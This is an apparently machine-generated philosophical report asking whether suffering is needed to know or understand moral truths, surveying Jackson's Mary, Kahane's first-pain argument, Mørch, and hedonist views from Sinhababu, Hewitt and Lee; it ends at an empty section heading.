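# Does suffering give access to moral truth? Whether feeling pain is needed to understand morality

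## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Whether a person must have suffered to understand morality is a question in moral epistemology, the philosophical study of how people come to know right from wrong. Some philosophers hold that a mind that had never suffered could not grasp why suffering is bad, and so would miss something central to ethics. Others hold that concepts, evidence and reasoning are enough, so a person can learn that cruelty is wrong without having suffered, much as she can learn that arsenic is poisonous without taking it.

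A physician born with the rare inability to feel pain could still become an expert on it. She could learn which nerves carry the signals and which drugs block them, and predict what a patient with a given injury will say and do. If asked why torture is wrong, she could answer that the victims desperately want it to stop, that it damages them for years afterwards, and that nobody may use a person in that way. This is a good answer, but people disagree about whether it leaves anything out and, if so, whether the missing part is moral knowledge or only familiarity with a sensation.

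Torture is a complicated example because its standard definitions refer to suffering, not pain, as Massin observes in *Suffering Pains*. According to him, waterboarding, sensory deprivation and disorientation cause intense suffering but no pain. The physician has never felt pain, but she may still have suffered, since she has presumably felt fear, and perhaps humiliation or grief.

### Pain, unpleasantness and suffering

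Pain is a bodily sensation. It has a sensory part (a location, an intensity, and a quality such as burning or stabbing), and it is usually unpleasant. Unpleasantness is the felt badness of an experience. Nausea and loneliness are unpleasant without being pains, and a few neurological patients report pains that are not unpleasant. Suffering is an unpleasant experience, bodily or emotional, that the subject minds. A knock on the elbow hurts for a moment, but few people would say they had suffered from it.

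This report follows the philosopher Michael Brady's account of suffering in *Suffering as Experiential* (2022). On this account, a person suffers if and only if she has an unpleasant experience and an occurrent desire that this whole experience not be occurring. Brady analyses an unpleasant experience as a sensation together with a desire that the sensation not be occurring. A desire is occurrent when it is active in the mind at that moment, for example by drawing attention or prompting action. Someone who would generally prefer to be rid of a dull ache, but forgets about it all afternoon, does not suffer from it during that time. Having an occurrent desire that an experience stop, or minding it, does not require great powers of reflection. Brady thinks that a one-year-old can mind an unpleasant noise.

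His colleague Jennifer Corns argues in *Pain and Suffering* (2024) that suffering is a significant disruption to agency, not a feeling. She defines an agent as an individual that is distinct from its environment and can use its capacities to change that environment, in accordance with norms that concern its own integrity as that kind of agent. A human being has many forms of agency at once, including biological, social, familial and financial. A person suffers when an illness takes away their capacities, when there is no drinkable water, or when they can no longer do what being a good friend requires. Unpleasant feelings usually come with such disruptions, but Corns holds that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for suffering, and that some suffering is not conscious.

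Brady replies that people newly in love cannot think, eat or sleep, and they neglect their friends and their work. Their agency is badly disrupted, yet they feel wonderful. He also argues that disruption to a person's agency does not explain why pain is bad for her. Nor does the harm to others explain it, such as the £10 billion a year that chronic pain costs the British health service by some estimates. He thinks pain is bad because it hurts, and that we would not know what to say to someone who did not understand this. The physician is very nearly that person, since she can say and believe that pain is bad because it hurts, but whether she understands it is in dispute.

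The choice of definition changes the question. Corns accepts that suffering is constant and inevitable on her view, so there would be hardly any minds that had never suffered. On that view, a being with no feelings could also suffer whenever something thwarted its projects. The dispute over moral knowledge is about what *feeling* bad contributes, so the experiential sense is more useful here. Readers who side with Corns can still ask the same question about felt suffering.

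### Knowing, understanding and being moved

Moral knowledge is knowing that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Moral understanding is grasping why, well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. A small child whose father tells her it is wrong to tease the dog may know that it is wrong, but if she has no idea whether teasing the cat is wrong, she does not yet understand why.

Moral motivation, the readiness to act on what one knows, is distinct from moral knowledge. A man may know that he ought to visit his sick aunt and feel no inclination to go. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers quotes a lecture remark in which Kant supposed that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know objects without being moved by them. So if people who lack some feeling behave coldly, that alone does not show that they are ignorant of anything.

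With these distinctions in hand, the view that suffering gives access to moral truth divides into three claims of decreasing strength:

- The knowledge claim: without having suffered, one cannot know moral truths, or at least those about suffering.
- The understanding claim: one can know such truths without having suffered, but one cannot fully understand them.
- The aid claim: suffering helps people to see moral truths which they can also reach in other ways.

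If the physician knows that torture is wrong but has never suffered, the knowledge claim is false. This holds even if she knows it only because her teachers told her, provided that one can learn a moral truth that way. A defender of the understanding claim could still say that she knows torture is wrong but not why. To answer him, she would have to judge well in cases nobody had taught her, such as whether it wrongs a patient to use a drug that paralyses her during surgery, leaves her awake, and afterwards erases her memory of it. Even then, the defender could insist that she does not "fully" understand, but his claim has little content until he says what difference the missing part would make. The aid claim is the easiest to believe. It is a claim about degree, and the interesting question is how suffering compares with other aids, such as conversation or novels.

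The knowledge claim also has a narrow version, which covers only moral truths about suffering, such as that suffering is bad, and a wide version, which covers all moral truths. Some moral truths, such as that one should keep a promise or divide a cake fairly, don't seem to be about suffering, so anyone who defends the wide version has to argue that they ultimately rest on it.

A neighbouring debate asks whether moral knowledge comes through conscious experience of any kind. In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy discuss an example from the philosopher Preston Werner, in which two people watch some youths pour gasoline on a cat. Norma reacts as most adults would. Pathos has impaired empathy and doesn't feel the jolt that goes with a racing heart. Werner argues that Norma's experience represents the burning as bad and that Pathos's does not. Even if Werner is right, Pathos lacks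 only one way of finding out that the act is wrong, and he might still reason his way to it. Unlike the physician, who lacks a certain kind of past experience, Pathos lacks a present response to the cat. Shepherd and Levy also take seriously the worry that consciousness may contribute nothing in such cases, because what a mental state represents, or its reliable connection with the world, could be enough to provide the moral knowledge.

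The question here is whether suffering is necessary for moral insight, or at least useful. Suffering could be either without being sufficient, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire but not enough to start one. Corns doubts that suffering teaches any general lesson. She thinks that whether it teaches anything, and what, depends on who suffers and what the suffering disrupts. Her examples of lessons include that we are vulnerable, that we sometimes depend on others and that we are adaptable. These are worth knowing, but they are mostly facts about oneself and the world, and a person could learn all of them without coming to see that it is wrong to make others suffer.

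### Four reasoners

Four kinds of reasoner, some real and some imagined, help separate the things that the physician's case combines. Describing them requires two more terms. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences that feel like something to the one who has them. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. As Chalmers notes, people also use "sentience" for consciousness in general, which causes confusion because a being could perhaps be conscious without ever feeling good or bad.

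The physician is a human who has never felt pain. She is sentient and can feel most ordinary sorrows, so her case tests the importance of pain but is little help in judging the importance of suffering in general. Another case is a human who, like many fortunate people, has felt only mild pain, such as headaches, grazed knees or a wasp sting. Whether this person is much better placed than the physician to judge torture depends on whether agony is a stronger form of what she has felt or a different kind of experience.

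Chalmers uses the word "Vulcan" for a being that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the television Vulcans do have emotions and have learned to control them. Chalmers's Vulcans perceive, think and act consciously, and may aim to advance science or to help those around them. He knows of no actual human like this. One objection is that such a being is impossible, because thinking always brings some feeling with it, if only of effort or curiosity. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, agrees that human thought is full of such feelings but finds it hard to show that all thought must be.

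The last reasoner is an agent with no consciousness. Philosophers discuss an extreme version, the zombie, which is physically or functionally identical to a human being but has no experiences. Shepherd doubts that anyone can really conceive of a zombie. The argument here doesn't require one, since it could use any non-conscious system that reasons well, whether or not it resembles a human being inside. The Vulcan and the non-conscious agent are both reasoners without feeling, meaning that they reason well but have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Kant's idea that morality applies to rational beings as such would seem to include them.

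Most writing about Vulcans and zombies is about whether they matter morally, and opinions differ sharply. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whose view Shepherd reports with some sympathy, thinks that conscious beings without feelings would have nothing at stake. Here the question is what such beings can *know*. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a newborn baby matters morally without knowing any ethics, and a zombie might know a great deal of ethics without mattering. The two questions are still connected in one way. Chalmers describes his Vulcans as judging that their goals are valuable, and if the knowledge claim is true, then at least a Vulcan's judgement that it is good to relieve suffering could not be knowledge.

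### Mary, and the hurtfulness of pain

The best-known argument that experience teaches what study cannot is about colour. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Jackson asks whether she learns anything when she leaves the room or gets a colour monitor.

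It seems obvious to Jackson that Mary learns something about the world and about people's visual experience of it, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete. But she already had all the physical information. He concludes that there is more to know than physical information, and that physicalism, the thesis that all correct information is physical, is false. He adds that the same argument works for bodily sensations, and his list of what physical information leaves out begins with "the hurtfulness of pains".

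The physician is Mary with pain in the place of colour. She has no phenomenal concept of pain, that is, no way of thinking about it by having, recalling or imagining it. Nor does she have acquaintance with it, a direct awareness of a thing which some philosophers hold to be a kind of knowledge distinct from knowing truths about it. Still, Mary's discovery is about what red looks like, and there is nothing moral in that. To get from her room to the knowledge claim takes two premises:

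1. Someone who has never suffered does not know what suffering is like.
2. Someone who does not know what suffering is like cannot know that it is bad.

Jackson's story supports the first premise but not the second. Someone could accept everything he says about Mary and still hold that the physician knows as well as anyone that pain is bad, because she knows how much people want to be rid of it.

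In the same paper, Jackson mentions Hume's example of a person who knows some shades of blue and can work out what other shades would look like. The human who has felt only mild pain may be able to work out what severe pain is like in the same way. If so, the first premise should not require experience of every kind and degree of suffering. Jackson also distinguishes knowing what an experience is like from knowing what it is like to be the person who has it. So even a physician who came to feel pain would not learn from this what torture was like for a particular victim.

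### Two older versions

The idea is much older than the thought experiment. In Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon*, from 458 BC, the chorus of old men sings that Zeus made it a law that people learn through suffering, and that good sense comes even to those who do not want it. The chorus treats suffering as a harsh way to learn, but does not claim it is the only way. People seem to learn restraint and a sense of their own limits from suffering as much as anything about their duties to others.

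Rousseau comes closer to claiming that pain is necessary. In the second book of *Emile, or Education* (1762), his treatise on the upbringing of an imaginary boy, he warns against sparing a child every discomfort, and says that a man who did not know pain would know neither human tenderness nor the sweetness of pity. But pity is a feeling and a motive, and a man without it might still know that he ought to help. Rousseau could therefore be right about pity even if moral knowledge does not require pain. He also writes in the same book that "except bodily suffering and remorse, all our woes are imaginary". If that is true, the physician is far more sheltered than if grief and loneliness are also real evils.

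### What different kinds of evidence could establish

Philosophical argument can test the second premise, that one must know what suffering is like to know that it is bad. Clinical cases can show how people actually come by their moral views, which philosophical argument cannot. If even one person who had never felt pain explained and extended moral judgements about it as well as anybody else, that would refute the knowledge claim and count strongly against the understanding claim. Both results would apply only to pain, because she would have suffered in other ways. Experiments and surveys can show that pain changes people's judgements, but this supports the aid claim only if there is an independent reason to call the change an improvement.

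Research on people who learn about unfamiliar experiences only from words can help show how much of the missing knowledge others can pass on. An artificial system that reasoned well about ethics would be evidence about reasoners without feelings, provided that it had none, which is hard to establish. If it had learned from the writings of people who suffered, its success would suggest that a reasoner doesn't need to suffer personally to understand morality. It would leave open whether anyone could have reached the same knowledge in a world where nobody had ever suffered.

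## The thought experiment of feeling pain for the first time

Jackson's story about Mary gives no reason to think that someone must know what suffering is like to know that it is bad. An argument by the philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009), could give one. He argues that an agent who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or of what people have reason to do. His main target is internalism, a theory about what it takes to have a reason, and he argues that internalists cannot explain what she learns.

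### Reasons and desires

Internalists about reasons hold that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a motive she already has or could reach from her existing motives by sound deliberation. Externalists think that a person can have a reason whatever her motives are. Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), a classic defence of internalism, illustrates the difference with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family tells him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Internalists say that Owen has no reason to join if nothing he cares about would lead him to want to, however well he reflected. His family would still insist that he has one.

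Williams thinks people can want to do something without having a reason to do it. If a man wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. People can also have reasons they are unaware of, because they don't know a fact that would move them. Williams counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among a person's motives, and he thinks deliberation can change them. Someone who imagines more concretely what an outcome would be like may stop wanting it.

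Internalism is attractive partly because reasons must be able to explain what people do. Williams argues that only something that motivates the agent can explain an intentional action, and that the truth of what Owen's family says could never explain one by itself. Internalists can also easily explain why most people have reason to avoid pain, since most people want to avoid it. But they must say that the reason depends on a motive of this kind, and Kahane thinks that a first experience of pain is evidence against this.

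### The argument in steps

One way to reconstruct his argument is as follows:

1. An agent has never felt pain, but she knows every fact that people can learn without feeling it.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns what pain is like.
3. She thereby learns something about reasons too, namely that there is reason to avoid a feeling like this.
4. If internalism were true, this reason would depend on her motives, and she could have discovered it only by discovering something about them.
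5. What she discovered was about the pain. Its feel gives her the reason, whatever her motives happen to be.
6. Therefore internalism is false.

Kahane adds that the argument raises similar problems for other subjectivist and constructivist theories, on which value comes from people's attitudes or from some procedure of practical reasoning. Hedda Hassel Mørch's paper *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* describes his agent as learning why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. A footnote in the paper gives his target as externalism, but this must be a slip, because his own abstract names internalism, and externalists can accept that pain gives people reasons regardless of what they want.

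Mørch imagines a version of Mary who was born unable to feel pain, develops a cure, takes it, and then burns her hand. But this Mary, like the physician from the previous section, has presumably suffered in other ways, so she would have learned any general lesson about bad experiences years before the burn. The argument works better with one of Chalmers's Vulcans, who somehow acquires the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings and then touches a stove.

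### What she already knew

Before the woman in the thought experiment first felt pain, everybody had told her that pain is bad. If she already knew this, it is unclear what was left for her to learn. If she didn't, because people cannot really know it without having felt pain, then the argument assumes the claim it is supposed to support.

Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, cites Kahane for the claim that anyone who doesn't know how pain feels is not in a position to know that it is bad. Lee's own discussion suggests one reason to believe this. Someone with a purely functional concept of pain thinks of it as whatever state injuries cause and whatever makes people cry out and pull away. Lee finds it plausible that she could not work out from this concept alone that pain is bad. He may well be right, since plenty of states make creatures pull away from things without being bad in themselves.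 But the agent in the thought experiment can also rely on a library full of testimony from people who know how pain feels and agree almost unanimously that it is bad.

Burning her hand gives the agent a new thought, but not necessarily a truth that she hadn't already learned from the library. She can now think, "There is reason to avoid feeling like *this*", which she could not have thought before because she had nothing for "this" to refer to. Similarly, a woman who has heard that her new neighbour is a dentist can think, "*He* is a dentist", when she meets him, but she already knew that he was one. The agent might also discover that pain is much worse than she had supposed. That would be a new truth, but better evidence could have corrected her without her feeling pain. She could have studied what people will pay, or which operations they will risk, to be rid of it.

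A more promising idea is that she learns *why* pain is bad. Before the accident she could say that pain is bad because it hurts, but she had only picked up the word "hurts" from other people. Now she can see what they meant, and some of her judgements might improve. If she had thought of pain mainly in terms of groans and flinching, she might have seen little to object to in the earlier case, where a drug paralyses a patient during surgery but leaves her awake. After the burn she would see the objection at once. This is a real gain in moral understanding, but its size depends on how well she was taught, because an agent who had often heard that the feeling matters rather than the groans would have judged the case correctly from the start.

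### Mørch's version: why people avoid pain

Mørch applies the idea of learning why to psychology instead of ethics. In Mørch's version, when Mary burns her hand, she thinks that this is what pain is like, and also that she now understands why people try to avoid it. The second thought is a claim about what people do, and it would be true even if nothing were good or bad.

According to Mørch, the explanation is unusual because it does not lead to a further question. Chemists can explain a law of chemistry by a law of physics, but physicists cannot explain why the fundamental laws of physics hold. If someone asks why people avoid pain, Mary can answer that it feels like *this*, and she won't wonder why people avoid something that feels like this.

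Mørch introduces Maya to bring out a second feature. Maya has never felt pain either, and she doesn't know, as Mary does, that pain makes people avoid it. She steps barefoot on a sharp nail, and it feels horrible. Mørch thinks Maya could predict from this one experience that she, and anyone else who has this feeling, will try to avoid it in future unless they have another reason not to. Scientists sometimes generalise from a single experiment too, but they rely on earlier evidence that nothing interfered with the result. Maya needs no such evidence, because only her own competing motives could stop pain from making her avoid it, and she can notice those directly.

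Mørch changes the story to address the possible objection that Maya has simply watched herself flinch. In the new version, Maya is curious about pain, has trained herself to control her reflexes, and holds on to an electrified wire until the current stops. She never sees herself avoid the pain, but she would still conclude that it would have made her let go if she had not been determined to study it. This does not fully answer the objection, because Maya would presumably feel an urge to let go, and she may be generalising from that one experience of pain together with an urge.

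Mørch finds it inconceivable that pain, if it has some effects because of how it feels, could make us seek more of it or leave us indifferent when we have no other motive. By contrast, we can easily imagine billiard balls passing through each other, even if we assume that they have some causal powers. Mørch infers that pain appears to have the power to make people try to avoid it, and that we should trust this appearance unless we have a reason not to. Since no physical fact explains any regularity in this way, she concludes that physicalism is false.

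Mørch has to qualify the regularity that people try to avoid pain. People who clean wounds, accept punishment or enjoy masochism put up with pain because they have other motives. A paralysed person who is convinced that she cannot escape a pain may stop trying, so the regularity covers only people who believe they can avoid it. Because a few neurological patients report pain that does not bother them, Mørch also restricts the argument to pain with its usual unpleasantness.

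If this is right, experience can teach someone why a thing happens after she has learned from books that it happens. This gives some support to the idea behind the understanding claim. But it doesn't yet concern morality, because understanding a motive from the inside is different from seeing that it is justified. A man who feels jealousy for the first time may come to understand why people read their partners' letters without learning that they should. If pain is different, it is because it seems to give people a good reason to act as they do, and Kahane has to establish this.

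Kahane suggests that his argument could be turned against physicalism, though he does not develop the idea. Mørch compares such an argument with her own, and one of the two weaknesses she sees in it is that physicalists can deny that there are any normative facts. She quotes Chalmers, who holds that experiences force themselves on us but moral facts do not. Kahane replies that the badness of pain does seem to force itself on us, through an experience. Mørch accepts that this might support realism about moral facts, just as her own argument supports realism about causal powers. But she thinks some physicalists will find it easier to deny that pain is bad than to deny that it has the power to move us.

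The other weakness is that a physicalist has more ways to explain normative knowledge away. If people who call pain bad are expressing an attitude towards it, or prescribing that others avoid it, then the agent who burns her hand may have gained a new ability to do this without learning any new fact. Mørch thinks it is much harder to find an ability that could take the place of an explanation.

### Three replies to Mary, applied to pain

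Physicalists have three standard replies to the original story, and each gives a different account of what happens when someone first feels pain.

One reply is that Mary gains new abilities but learns no new facts. The best-known defender of this reply is the philosopher David Lewis (1983), who uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, in his postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*. He grants that you cannot learn what Vegemite tastes like from any amount of information. On his view, tasting it gives you the ability to recognise and imagine the taste, and to predict your own behaviour, such as whether you would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Similarly, the agent who burns her hand becomes able to recognise pain, remember it, and imagine how she would react to more of it. If that is all she gains, she learns no new moral truth, and the thought experiment does not support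 the knowledge claim.

The understanding claim holds up better against this reply, because moral understanding is partly an ability. If being able to imagine pain makes someone better at explaining moral truths and judging new cases, the burn has improved her moral understanding even though it has taught her no new fact. So a defender of the understanding claim could accept Lewis's account of tasting Vegemite.

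Mørch argues that abilities cannot account for everything Mary learns about pain. When we feel pain, we also seem to learn why people avoid it. Evolution might have given people an innate tendency to expect avoidance after pain, but they could have this tendency without seeing any reason for it. Infants, for example, seem to expect that objects cannot move each other without contact, yet we find no apparent reason why action at a distance would be impossible, and we can conceive of it if we try. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* contains a more general objection. Even if Mary gains only abilities, she might gain them by learning new facts. Likewise, the burnt agent's new skill at judging cases might rest on a truth she has just discovered.

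Jackson later came to see Mary's apparent discovery as an intuition that needs explaining. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he suggests that it comes from the very unusual way she gets certain information about relations and functions. In everyday life, such information takes a lot of work to collect, as when someone finds out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. Applied to pain, the suggestion would be that the agent gets in an instant what she had previously pieced together from textbooks about injury, aversion and distress, and mistakes the new way of getting this information for new information.

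The second standard reply is that Mary acquires a new concept for an old fact. Goff explains in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism* that physicalists used to think the concept of pain picks out whichever brain state plays the role of pain in humans, so Mary learns nothing new. Many now accept that she gains a phenomenal concept, but insist that it picks out a physical property she already knew about under another description. Similarly, people once discovered that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet.

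If this is what happens when the agent burns her hand, she already knew, in her own way, that pain is bad, and she has found a new way to think about that fact. Whether this counts as new knowledge depends on how finely one divides up truths. Someone who learns that the morning star is the evening star does seem to learn something, although there is only one planet. But learning of this kind would be a weak basis for the knowledge claim, because on this reply she knew the fact before she felt pain.

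Mørch objects that a new concept cannot make an old fact explain more than it did. She considers the philosopher John Perry's example of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for whoever is making the mess, and then notices that the torn sack is in his own trolley. He already knew that somebody was making a mess. The new thought "It's me" explains why he stops and rearranges the sack, but only because he already wanted not to make a mess. Mørch thinks that pain makes people try to avoid it even without such a prior desire. Perry's shopper is still quite a good model for the moral question, though. An agent who already wanted to spare people bad experiences might act very differently once she could think "So this is what they go through", and she would not need any new moral belief to do so.

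According to the third reply, Mary becomes acquainted with an experience but doesn't learn a new truth about it. A man who has read everything about Venice and then sees it for the first time comes to know the city in a new way, even if he learns no new facts about it. Similarly, the agent already knew that pain is bad, and she becomes acquainted with pain when she first feels it.

Kahane may still have an answer to this reply. If the badness of pain is part of how it feels, someone who feels pain experiences its badness directly and no longer has to take anybody's word for it. She would have better grounds for a belief she already held, like a juror who sees a scar after only hearing about it. But if badness is something that people judge pain to have, the burn acquaints her only with a sensation that she already believed to be bad.

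### What internalists can say

Internalists have a simpler account of the burnt hand. The agent acquires a new desire for the feeling to stop, and that desire gives her a reason. Brady's analysis of unpleasant experience includes a desire that the sensation not be occurring, so on his view she could not have had the experience without the desire. Internalists therefore need not suppose that she has discovered a reason that holds regardless of what she wants.

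The problem with this account is that she seems to discover a reason she had all along. With her hand under the cold tap, she may think she ought to have worn oven gloves. An internalist can agree, because Williams allows for reasons people don't know about. But he ties these reasons to what the person would be moved to do if she knew the relevant facts and deliberated well, and it is doubtful that deliberation could have helped her. Williams says people can change their desires by imagining what something would be like, but she could not imagine pain because she had no experience of it to draw on.

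Her reason to wear the gloves can be explained more simply. Most people want to avoid experiences they would hate, and she had heard that she would hate this one. She could have reasoned from that ordinary desire and belief before she ever felt pain. To rule out this explanation, Kahane would need an agent who didn't care at all whether she would later have experiences she hated. Internalists would then have to say that this agent had no reason to wear the gloves, which many people will find incredible. They could reply that she is so unlike any real person that we should not put much trust in our reactions to her.

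Kahane could also appeal to how things seem to the person feeling pain for the first time. She attends to the pain, not to her desires, and the pain seems to give her the reason. However, *The authority and politics of epiphanic experience* offers a reading of Williams on which we should expect this. On that reading, an agent's motives explain why certain facts are reasons for her, but she need not think about her motives when she deliberates, and the reasons may not seem to her to depend on them. Similarly, a pupil who says that two and three make five "for us" has misunderstood something, even if arithmetic does depend on human practices.

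The reply does not prove internalism. Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that even if pain is bad only when people dislike it, its badness could still be objective and due to how it feels. So although a desire arises whenever the agent is in pain, the desire may not be what makes the pain bad.

But externalists also face a problem, which parallels an objection to the original Mary argument. Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, quotes a passage in which Mary becomes an expert on "ectoplasm", an imaginary non-physical substance that underlies all mental life. Even with a complete theory of ectoplasm, she would still not know what red looks like, just as she didn't when she had a complete theory of the brain. So if the argument refuted materialism, it would also refute dualism. Now suppose that the agent who has never felt pain has read and believes a complete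 and correct book of externalist ethics, which says that everyone has reason to avoid pain whatever they desire. When she burns her hand, she will still feel that she has learned something. That feeling therefore can't be evidence that externalism is true, because she already had the whole externalist theory and it did not contain what she was missing.

This makes the argument look weak as an objection to internalism, but how people come to know about pain is a partly separate question. An internalist could agree that people have to feel pain to learn that they have a reason to avoid it, just as some people have to climb a tower to learn that they are afraid of heights.

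### From a burnt hand to morality

If the argument works, it supports the narrow version of the understanding claim, which covers moral truths about suffering. It doesn't support the knowledge claim, because the story doesn't show that the agent failed to know that pain is bad when other people told her so. Kahane would need to show that nobody can learn this from testimony. The agent learns something from the burn, but she could still have known for years that pain is bad. The understanding claim requires only that her old explanation, "because it hurts", was missing something that the burn supplied. That is plausible, although a critic can still ask which cases she now judges better than a well-taught agent would. The aid claim follows more easily, since a burn is at least a very quick way to grasp why pain is bad.

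Even the understanding claim needs further premises to support a conclusion about morality. When the agent burns her hand on the stove, she learns about a reason to protect it, but an egoist could learn the same thing. To conclude that hurting others is wrong, she must also accept that their pain feels bad to them as hers does to her, and that this gives her a reason too. The burn may help her imagine how their pain feels, but it is hard to see how she could learn from it that their pain gives her a reason. If she did accept that other people's bad experiences matter, she probably accepted it before she ever felt pain.

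The argument also requires very little suffering, only the pain of one nail for Maya and of one burn for Mørch's Mary. Almost everyone has felt that much pain before starting school. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that people who have suffered greatly understand morality better than people who have suffered little.

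## Whether introspection on pain shows that it is bad

The woman who burns her hand would learn directly that pain is bad if its badness were part of how it feels. Several philosophers hold that it is. They think people can discover that their pains are bad by introspection (attending to their own experiences), just as they can discover that the experience of looking at a lemon is bright. If introspection were the only way to discover this, the knowledge claim would be true, at least for moral truths about suffering.

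### Three versions of the view

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, defends the most ambitious version. He argues that pleasure is the only thing we can know to be good, and unpleasantness the only thing we can know to be bad. The first half of his argument leads towards complete scepticism about morality:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
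2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions.
3. So there is widespread error about morality.
4. Where there is widespread error about a topic, we should keep only the beliefs that we formed by reliable processes.
5. If there is widespread error about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So we should give up all our moral beliefs.

One of Sinhababu's examples of disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that a modern reader who feels sure that the Greeks were wrong and she is right should still expect her own moral beliefs to be full of mistakes, because other people's are. Similarly, she has never seen her appendix but believes she has one because other people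 do.

Sinhababu avoids scepticism by rejecting the fifth step. He thinks that introspection is a reliable way to find out what our experiences are like, and that it produces a few moral beliefs. Someone who looks at a lemon and attends to her experience can tell that the experience is bright. In the same way, she can tell that a pleasure is good when she attends to it, and that things have got worse when she suddenly feels pain. Sinhababu admits that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, but says that his doubts disappear when he eats or drinks something tasty.

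Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, compares this use of introspection to Galileo's use of the telescope. People had found the telescope reliable for distant things on earth, so they had reason to trust it when Galileo saw moons around Jupiter. Sinhababu argues that introspection is likewise reliable about the volume of sounds we hear, so we should trust it about the goodness of pleasure. However, moons are visible objects, like the ships and towers on which people had tested the telescope. Critics doubt that goodness and badness are the kind of thing anyone can find by introspection, and the reliability of introspection about volume and brightness does not show that they are.

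In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Hewitt (2008) holds that introspection reveals a felt quality shared by all bad experiences, such as pain, fear and despair, though they differ in many other ways. She thinks this quality *is* intrinsic badness and the source of our concept of badness. She developed the view further in a book, *The Feeling of Value*, under the name Rawlette (2016). On this account, the badness of a pain is objective because it does not depend on what anyone thinks of the pain, just as having a red experience does not depend on what the person believes about it.

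Perhaps there is no such quality, and a pain is just a sensation together with an urge to get away from it. Hewitt imagines a woman who smiles and requests another pinprick each time someone pricks her, though she feels awful and cannot make her body show it. She also mentions newborn babies, who seem to feel pain even though they cannot plan to avoid anything and at first cry only by reflex. These examples make it plausible that feeling bad is more than behaving in a certain way. They are less effective against the view that feeling bad is a matter of *wanting* the sensation to stop, since the woman wants that very much.

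Lee defends a more modest view he calls metaethical experientialism, on which facts about what experiences are like explain which experiences are good or bad. He means that anyone who knows what a certain pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad, and that nothing could feel exactly like that without being bad. He does not claim that only pleasure and pain matter. Friendship and knowledge could be good too, and people might have to learn that in some other way.

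Lee recommends that readers with doubts heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it, and ask whether anyone having exactly that experience would be having a bad experience. He accepts that this may not convince a determined sceptic. He treats the badness of pain as a reasonable starting point and asks whether any argument forces him to abandon it.

### From "this feels bad" to "this is bad"

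"This feels bad" can mean just that an experience is unpleasant, while "this is bad" means that it makes things worse, for the person who has it or for the world. Perhaps a pain can feel bad without being bad, as a suitcase can feel heavy without being heavy.

Lee answers by imagining that a demon has caused all your experiences since birth. If you found this out, you would conclude that most of the things you had seen, such as tomatoes, were unreal, but you would still think that something bad had happened when you were in pain. Lee concludes that the badness of a pain is unlike the redness of a tomato, which an experience can represent when nothing red is there. This seems right, but it only shows that the badness belongs to the experience and not to something outside it. Someone who thinks that pain is bad because people hate it would also say that your pains were bad, since you really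 did hate them.

Lee agrees that "this is bad" does not follow logically from "this is painful" without the further premise that painful things are bad. But Lee thinks this objection proves little, because the same is true of any two different descriptions. The important question is whether someone could know everything about how a pain feels and still not be in a position to know that it is bad.

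Lee's best evidence that introspection on pain shows that it is bad comes from a character he calls the hedonic invert. The invert's pains hurt just as much as ours do, but he concludes from how they feel that they are good. Some philosophers think that a perfectly rational person could believe that it is permissible to kill for fun. But Lee knows of nobody who has argued that the invert could be perfectly rational. He thinks this is because the invert has the best possible evidence that pain is bad and draws the opposite conclusion from it.

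Another explanation of the invert's apparent confusion is that he calls his pain good while desperately wanting it to stop. This conflict is odd whether or not pain is objectively bad. A better test is the nihilist, who thinks nothing is good or bad. She knows how a migraine feels, hates it and takes a pill, but denies that it is bad in any sense beyond this. Lee says she is denying something she could easily know, like a philosopher who denies that there are tables. That may be so, but she doesn't seem to have missed anything about the migraine.

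The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related objection in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). Some philosophers think that value is something over and above any natural fact, including facts about how an experience feels. If they are right, a person could be directly aware of how her pain feels without being aware of its badness. So anyone who appeals to direct awareness to show that pain is bad has to deny that its badness is separate from how it feels.

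Sinhababu and Hewitt do say this, but they then have to explain why the feeling should be called "bad" in the moral sense. Sinhababu sees that identifying the two is not enough, since a person can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it. He adds a theory of moral concepts, on which good things are those that feelings like hope and delight accurately represent. He also suggests that feelings represent things by resembling them, so that sadness felt for a sad friend accurately represents the friend's mood. Hope and delight are pleasant, so what they accurately represent is pleasure. Nobody could confirm this theory just by introspecting on a pleasure, such as a delicious taste, and Sinhababu leaves its full defence for another time. His case that pain is morally bad therefore depends on much more than introspection.

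### Pain and dislike

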